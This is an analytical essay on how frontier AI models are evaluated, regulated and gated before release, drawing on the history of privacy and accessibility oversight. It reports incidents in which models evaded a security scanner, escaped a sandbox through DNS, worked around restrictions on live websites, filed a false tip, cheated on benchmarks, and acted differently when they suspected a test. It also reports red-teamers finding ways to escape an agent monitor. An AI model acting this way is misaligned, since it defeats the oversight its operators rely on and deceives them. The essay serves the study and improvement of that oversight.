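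The first review is in some ways the more important, because an AI agent can damage a company's systems, or someone else's, while only employees use it. In many industries, a product can do little harm before it goes on sale. One model used by OpenAI staff evaded a security scanner through a series of steps that each looked acceptable. OpenAI paused staff use of the model, built new evaluations from such incidents and began to monitor whole sequences of actions.

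OpenAI also wants structured safety documents before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. Ideally these would be "safety cases", a method used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company cancelled GPT-6.1, calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they can't yet be as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

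An incident at OpenAI on 20 September tested three claims that a safety case for a training run might make: that the model cannot reach the internet, that a monitor will notice if it does, and that staff can stop it quickly. The first claim was false, because an agent in training exploited a badly configured DNS server, part of the internet's address system, to send questions to an outside chatbot. The second held up well, because the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later. But the work continued for two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it.

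OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, not counting the time people take to decide to give that order.

### What the law requires

All of this was OpenAI's own procedure. Since 2025, legislators have also begun to require evaluations or reports about them.

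The EU's AI Act goes furthest, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by deliberately trying to make them misbehave. A code of practice from July 2025 explains how to comply. Signing it is optional, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company assesses four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model. It then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and sends a report on the model to the European Commission's AI Office. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that breach the Act.

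California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to TensorFeed, its strictest requirements apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and release a report with each new model. The law does not require any particular test or set a passing score.

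New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act close to California's law.

| | Test | Report | Result | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, for each covered model | To the AI Office | Risk must be acceptable by criteria the company sets | The AI Office |
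| SB 53 | Whatever the company's framework promises | Published at release, and to the state after a serious incident | None set by law | California's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Whatever the company's framework promises | Published, with serious incidents reported within 72 hours | None set by law | A new state office and New York's attorney general |

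A company that can be punished for breaking its own promises has a reason to promise less. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* for the EU and California, in addition to its Preparedness Framework. Not For Private Gain compared the two and found the legal document weaker. For example, the Preparedness Framework provides for work with outside testers, but under the legal document OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input" from them. The legal document also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, although the Hugging Face attack came from an unreleased one.

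OpenAI responds that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. That may be true of its practice, but California can more easily enforce the narrower document. Carrefour faced a similar problem when its own accessibility score counted against it in court.

Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level until it has reduced that risk. Evaluations inform this decision, but the company makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence. Its risk levels for loss of control are mostly "exploratory". It has set none for harmful manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand.

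None of these laws would clearly have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's legal framework concerns severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. An agent that lies about its work could contribute to such harm, but a regulator would have struggled to prove that from the two faults Jain described.

### Outside testers

Outsiders can test a model before release only if its developer gives them access. The British and American governments each have an institute that evaluates new models, largely through voluntary agreements with developers. Private groups such as METR and Apollo Research also depend on developers' cooperation. A developer can usually decide which version they see and for how long.

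OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes alignment tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. OpenAI released the model even though evaluation awareness had kept Apollo from reaching a verdict. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing results that were not reassuring, but an outside evaluator that can't reach a verdict evidently doesn't have the power to delay a launch.

Testers with deeper access have found more specific problems. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape monitoring, and that reinforcement learning runs were not monitored when the exercise began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable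 as GPT-6 Astra.

This was a much better check than PwC's assessment of Facebook, which had relied on managers' assertions. METR and Redwood attacked the system itself, and OpenAI changed it. But OpenAI had agreed to the work, and a company with more to hide could have refused. The FTC can approve or remove Facebook's privacy assessor, but no American regulator has that power over AI model evaluators. SB 53 requires a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but doesn't require it to use any.

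### Comparing models in public

A customer cannot easily compare two companies' system cards, because each company chooses its own tests. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which puts models from different developers through the same 25 scenarios and publishes how often they cheat:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
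| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the two Google models suggests that a company's name is a poor guide to how its models behave. The large differences are probably real, since chance could hardly turn 8% into 63% over a reasonable number of runs. The small ones are harder to interpret, because models with the same score can behave in different ways that a buyer would want to distinguish. With 25 equally weighted scenarios, a model would score 4% if it always cheated in one and never in the others, or if it cheated 4% of the time in every one.

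Developers now have a reason to improve their models' ranking, which could make the models more honest or only better at these 25 scenarios. Gray Swan's co-founders include Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, and OpenAI's model ranked first. The connection isn't evidence of bias, but anyone who relies on the ranking should know about it, and another group should repeat the tests.

### Reporting what went wrong

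On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

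In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report this, and the police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic did more than many companies would by investigating and publishing, but it did not warn the people affected promptly.

California's reporting duty would probably not have helped. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a false tip that hurt nobody falls well below the threshold. Such minor incidents are still useful evidence, because a model that evades a small restriction in a harmless case may do the same where more is at stake, and other developers can test for the same behavior.

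OpenAI's rule is broader than the law requires. The company investigates any safeguard failure, even if no one was harmed, and any employee can propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The company also looks for incidents itself, according to 日本時事新聞. This should reveal more cases than a duty limited to disasters, though OpenAI still makes the final decision on what to publish.

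### Proposals in December 2026

The AI Act refers to evaluations under standardised protocols, but there is still no agreed European standard that a developer could follow in place of the code. In January 2026, the US agency NIST published a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, on how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. The draft is voluntary and sets no pass mark. OpenAI says that ISO 42001 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework inform its approach, but both mainly concern how an organisation manages risk, so a company could follow them and still release a model that gives deceptive accounts of its work.

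The most detailed political proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for a law with five main parts:

- mandatory risk assessments
- testing by outsiders
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor

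Amodei opposes a general pause. In September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported a call for a slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

Sacks's objection has some basis. Anthropic already employs many evaluators, so mandatory testing would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing, and Edelman showed how regulated organisations can come to define compliance. But on-site inspectors and a government veto over training would restrict Anthropic as well. They would also take decisions away from companies, whereas the structures Edelman studied mostly left employers in charge. The objection is stronger against a law that makes companies write their own tests and then accepts the results.

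Amodei argues for a law partly because one company can achieve little alone. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. OpenAI, which makes a similar argument about competition, proposes that all leading developers should have to show adequate safeguards before their models exceed agreed limits (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). A company that stops alone can lose ground to rivals, just as the few companies that honoured Do Not Track gave up data that others kept.

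In a separate policy paper, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to strengthen public institutions so that they can evaluate models before release. It suggests making the first shared check a test of how well people can monitor a model, but it does not say where the limit should be or what a developer would have to show to pass.

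## Which mechanisms safety evaluation could borrow

The kind of shared check OpenAI proposes would need a pass mark, someone to run it and a consequence for failing. Privacy and accessibility specialists had to get the same things, and several writers have tried to work out which of these specialists' methods other fields should copy.

### What earlier comparisons recommend

In *Teaching the FATE Community about Privacy* (2023), Jason Hong, a computer scientist who has worked on privacy for about 20 years, ranks what worked to protect it. He puts law first, because the threat of large fines made companies think about what data they collect and why. He puts app stores second, because Apple and Google could remove any app that broke their rules. He writes that market pressure and public shaming helped a little, and that industry self-regulation failed.

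Hong was writing for people who study fairness and ethics in algorithmic systems, such as software that helps allocate housing. He expects law to matter most there too, because no single distributor controls such varied systems. His ranking is one expert's judgement. The studies of the GDPR and of Apple's tracking rule support his view that law and distributors both mattered, but none compares the two. His doubt about distributors applies less to the most capable AI models, which come from a few companies.

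In *Why is Accessibility So Hard?*, Tang (2024) applies Hong's ranking to accessibility and calls for more work on policy and on central support, such as accessibility rules enforced by app stores. Tang acknowledges relying heavily on Hong, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Tang also points out that access needs can conflict. On a video call, for example, visual information that helps one person may distract another.

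Wong looks inside companies, whereas Hong and Tang look for pressure from outside. Researchers have mostly offered designers tools, such as ethics checklists, which assume that the person using them can change the product, but the designer who objected to helping her company's client could not. Wong recommends changing review procedures, standards and laws so that people like her have something to rely on. He cites research in which staff used privacy impact assessments to raise concerns about fairness, and calls this "piggybacking".

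Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* (2025) compares AI testing with testing in eight other fields, based on case studies by outside experts. It describes strict testing before release in aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, which gives strong assurance but is expensive and slow to adapt. Cybersecurity and banking use tests more to reveal changing risks than to trigger penalties. In genome editing and nanoscience, it was hard to set risk limits before anyone knew how people would use the technology. Experts in all eight fields said that early choices about testing were difficult to undo.

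A later discussion, Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation*, warns that relying on release gates can weaken checks after release. Drug regulators focus so heavily on tests before sale that companies do not always carry out the follow-up studies they owe. Software companies faced less testing before release, and many came to pay outsiders who report security flaws. Microsoft sells AI products and so has an interest in flexible rules, but the warning is still reasonable.

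### Testable criteria and checks on every build

WCAG's success criteria worked best when they described a visible result that two evaluators would judge the same way, as with text contrast. Safety evaluators can write similar criteria for some behaviours. "The agent is honest" is like one of WCAG's broad guidelines. "The agent does not use a password that the user did not give it for the task" is more like a success criterion, because a program can check it from the log. It also leaves developers free to comply through training, instructions or tighter permissions.

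To apply such a criterion, evaluators still need to agree on a set of situations, a marking rule and a maximum failure rate. WCAG needs no maximum failure rate, because an image either has alt text or does not.

A criterion also covers only the situations its writers thought of. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, compares this with American drug trials between 1977 and 1993, when most early-phase trials excluded women who could become pregnant. The results could be sound for the men in the trials but provide little evidence about women. Gaikwad then gave a small open model 75 harmful requests in English and in each of five other languages. It gave no unsafe replies in English and 35 in the 375 attempts in other languages. Software translated the requests and marked the replies, so the exact rate is uncertain, but an English-only test would have missed the unsafe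 replies in other languages.

Automated checks spread among web developers because they were fast, cheap and rarely wrong about the faults they reported, even though they missed many others. Few tests of AI agents are as convenient. Bhardwaj (2026) calculates in *AgentAssay* that detecting a ten-point fall in an agent's success rate takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per complex run, checking 50 scenarios once costs $25,000 to $75,000. A team that changes its software several times a day cannot pay that for every change.

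Bhardwaj's testing software reduces the cost by stopping as soon as the results are clear. In Bhardwaj's own experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. The saving will be smaller when an agent's true failure rate is close to the limit. The software can also return "inconclusive" instead of forcing a pass or a failure from too few runs. For everyday use, developers need a small set of cheap tests that catch large faults, and a rule for when to run the expensive ones.

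### Buyers and distributors

Accessibility reports gained influence because buyers asked for them before signing a contract, and because the reports referred to a standard that anyone could test a product against. They were unreliable when nobody checked the vendor's answers. Roselli tells buyers to "be very wary" of vendor-written reports and to make sure a report uses the current version of the standard.

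Massachusetts's guidance, *AI product and software procurement*, already tells purchasers to obtain an Accessibility Conformance Report for an AI product. They could also request a report on safety tests at that point, but sellers have no agreed standard to report against.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a template for reporting red-team results. For each kind of harm, the developer would state how it tested, the exact number of trials and failures, whether the trials were independent, and the highest failure rate that remains plausible given the result. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials.

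A reported number of failures is hard to interpret unless the developer says whether it counts prompts or responses. In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic said that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had collected five responses to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A buyer needs that number to estimate how often staff will receive a harmful response. Even a complete form would need checking, which a large customer could do by having an independent tester repeat a random sample of the runs.

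Distributors had more power over privacy than most buyers did. Apple could enforce its tracking rule because developers needed the App Store and the phone could withhold the advertising identifier. The nearest equivalents for AI are cloud platforms that sell access to several companies' models and websites that host models for download. A cloud company could refuse to list a model until an outsider had tested it.

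But the leading developers also sell directly to customers, so they don't depend on any one platform. Some cloud companies build their own models or invest in companies that do, which gives them a conflict of interest like Apple's. A website also can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Frontier developers could act as distributors, since thousands of businesses build products on their models. A developer could require businesses to pass tests before connecting an agent to customers' mailboxes, and cut off access for any that refused. This would help with harms that appear only when a model becomes part of a larger system, but Microsoft's Amanda Craig Deckard thinks good methods for testing whole systems are even scarcer than those for testing models.

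### Law, publicity and the power to stop a launch

Legal duties changed products most clearly when they named a fault that an inspector could see, such as a banner that took more clicks to refuse cookies than to accept them. They worked less well when companies judged their own compliance or did not expect an inspection. Current AI laws mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable.

Oversight is easier when there are few frontier developers. Sweden's accessibility regulator has thousands of shopping sites to inspect, but only sixteen companies made the Seoul safety promises, so a regulator with enough skilled staff could examine every major release. It would need access to unreleased models and the power to choose the testers, as the FTC can for Facebook. Oversight would become harder as more companies, or people working with downloaded models, reached the same ability.

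Public comparison works when outsiders can test a product without its maker's permission. Hong's team graded the privacy of a million Android apps, and some developers publicly changed how they collected data, partly because of the bad press. Independent researchers found that commercial face recognition often failed on women and people with darker skin. Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and others then revised their systems or stopped offering them.

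Gray Swan's ranking applies the same idea to released AI models, but such rankings cannot cover models that companies use only internally. Public scoring doesn't guarantee that developers become more open, either. According to *What an Accessible AI Transparency Report Should Look Like*, developers' average score on a public transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Specialists could stop a launch when a clear rule supported them and only senior managers could grant an exception. Safety evaluators had this influence over GPT-6.1 Astra, but the limit they applied was not public. Companies could strengthen this arrangement by setting the limit before testing, naming the person who decides and recording every exception. Wong's idea of piggybacking could help at companies where evaluators have less power. Many of these companies already hold a security or privacy review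 before launch, and adding safety results to that meeting would give evaluators a deadline without a new procedure.

### Limits of the comparison

Unlike a web page with a missing image description, a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *SayDo* (2026) put language models in control of simulated robots and gave them hazardous tasks. One of the models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Two other open models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. Suspicion may not have caused these differences, and it did not always lead to caution. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a test and that refusing might be correct, then guessed that it was expected to carry out the task and did so.

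Regulators have faced this problem with cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers had found that the cars polluted more on ordinary roads by measuring their exhaust there. Evaluators of AI can likewise compare test results with records of real use, as OpenAI has begun to do. They can also measure how recognisable a test is before relying on it. The software that Li and colleagues released does this for any evaluation built for Inspect.

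A developer who knows exactly how a checker looks for keyboard faults can use that knowledge to fix them. Publishing the exact scenarios in a safety test is riskier, because the model may learn those scenarios and behave no better elsewhere. peralice found that Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on a benchmark designed to tempt models to cheat, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have exploitable flaws, and peralice tentatively thought the two models were similarly dishonest outside the obvious traps. Safety standards may therefore have to publish what they test for but keep the specific scenarios secret.

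Variation between runs makes small tests unreliable. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. At that rate, an evaluator who ran the test three times would have about an even chance of seeing no such actions.

Some harms also develop too slowly to appear in a test of one conversation. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends testing whole conversation histories, for example to see whether a system becomes increasingly certain about a doubtful interpretation of a user's life. Tests with simulated users can reveal that pattern, but only research with real people can show whether it hurts them.

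### A release gate, worked through

In the earlier example, an office agent finds a colleague's password. Suppose the company requires that fewer than 1% of runs involve the agent using such a password. Its evaluators write 300 different versions of the office, run the agent once in each and allow no failures.

If the true failure rate were exactly 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

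or just under 5%. A clean result therefore puts the 95% upper bound on the failure rate near 1%. Kaur gives 299 as the smallest number of runs that meets this standard.

An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, would have only a 74% chance of passing the gate. If the company instead allowed one failure in 473 runs, it would keep the same protection against a 1% failure rate, and the better agent would pass 92% of the time. The company must choose the rule before testing. If a team may repeat the 300-run test until it passes, an agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 40% chance of passing within ten attempts.

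It takes far more runs to find out whether a new version is worse than the old one. Suppose the failure rate may have risen from 1% to 2%. The standard formula for the number of runs per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change from p₁ to p₂. With failure rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs for each version. Kaur calculates that detecting an improvement from 1% to 0.5% would take 4,670 runs per version.

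The company can therefore match each check to the decision it supports. The costs below use Bhardwaj's range of $5 to $15 per run:

| When | Check | Cost | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every build | Ordinary tests of the code around the agent, such as whether its account can open the forbidden file | Almost nothing | A broken safeguard |
| Every build | 20 runs of the office test | $100 to $300 | A 20% failure rate, with a 99% chance of at least one failure. For a 1% rate the chance is only 18% |
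| Every release | 300 different offices, no failures allowed | $1,500 to $4,500 | That the failure rate is probably below 1% in offices like these |
| Major release | About 2,300 runs each of the old and new versions | $23,000 to $69,000 | A rise from 1% to 2%, with an 80% chance of detecting it |

Attacks by outside experts and careful reading of logs also belong in the last row, because both take people days or weeks. The first row deserves more attention than it usually gets in AI safety discussions. If the agent's account cannot use the colleague's password, the company depends much less on the agent's good behaviour. But the company still needs behavioural tests, because permissions cannot stop the agent from falsely reporting what it did.

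### When 300 runs are worth fewer

The calculation assumes the runs are independent. Suppose the evaluators write only 30 offices and run each one ten times. An agent that finds the password in one run is likely to find it in the other runs of that office. Kaur uses a standard but approximate correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per office and ρ measures how alike they are. With ρ = 0.1, the 300 runs count as about 158 independent runs, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1.9%.

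Failures cluster in practice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran each prompt three times on each model. 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures, and a small group of prompts caused most of the failures. An evaluator who happened to omit those prompts would think the models much safer than they were.

Evaluators can also easily run each prompt too few times. *The Instability of Safety* found that three runs per prompt gave the same majority verdict as 20 runs about 95% of the time, but a majority verdict counts a prompt as safe even if the model gives harmful answers in nine of 20 runs.

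Rare failures are the hardest case. To show that a failure happens less than once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator needs nearly 30,000 runs without a failure, which would cost $150,000 to $450,000 at the same prices. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 runs typically produce no failures, but that "zero is not a rate". The problem predates language models, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites research from 1993 on how many trials are needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate.

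A test that better separates dangerous models from acceptable ones helps more than a longer test. In Kaur's illustrative example, a team of attackers succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the team attacks a new model and fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

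Evaluators can check how well a test detects a fault by running it on a model they know has that fault. The British government's web team did something similar with its page of planted accessibility barriers. Kaur says laboratories often have suitable models but almost never report the results. For rare, disastrous failures, a company will still have to rely mainly on other protections, such as isolation and monitoring, and test those directly.

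### Would a fixed standard make safety worse?

Critics of fixed standards have two main objections. The first is that companies will do the minimum. *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) draws on experience at online platforms to contrast compliance, where a company asks how little it can do to avoid liability, with risk management, where it asks how much harm it can prevent while still meeting its goals. The second objection is that standards become outdated. pawn002 warns that AI benchmarks are already becoming shorthand for having checked, and will be hard to replace once purchasing rules depend on them.

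Accessibility overlays and the contrast formula support both objections. But vague principles such as privacy by design also invite minimal effort, and they give outsiders no criterion for disputing a company's claims, whereas the FTC had one when it disputed accessiBe's. A minimum is also useful while many products fall below it, and the cheating rates in Gray Swan's ranking suggest that many do.

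Minimal compliance does the most damage when people treat a pass as proof of safety. To prevent this, Kaur proposes stating exactly what a result supports. After 300 clean runs, the company could say that its agent probably uses a forbidden password less than 1% of the time in offices like those tested, but not that the agent is safe.

How well a standard ages depends partly on how people write it. pawn002 recommends giving each standard an expiry date, evidence that its tests catch the failures they are meant to catch, and places for affected people in the groups that write it. More than 40 organisations signed an objection that WCAG neglected people with cognitive and learning disabilities, but objecting gave them no vote on the text. Gaikwad makes a similar point about medicine, where women were regularly included in drug trials only after the regulator began to expect it.

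Safety evaluation could borrow W3C's separation of criteria from techniques. A law or contract could refer to a stable requirement, such as the one about passwords, while an independent body kept the test scenarios secret and replaced them regularly. Companies would object to a test that could change without notice, as the Department of Justice objected to W3C's changeable explanatory pages. The body could address much of that objection by announcing changes to the requirement well in advance and running older models on each new set of scenarios to show everyone whether the test had become harder. It could also include models with known faults in every round and retire any scenario that no longer revealed those faults.
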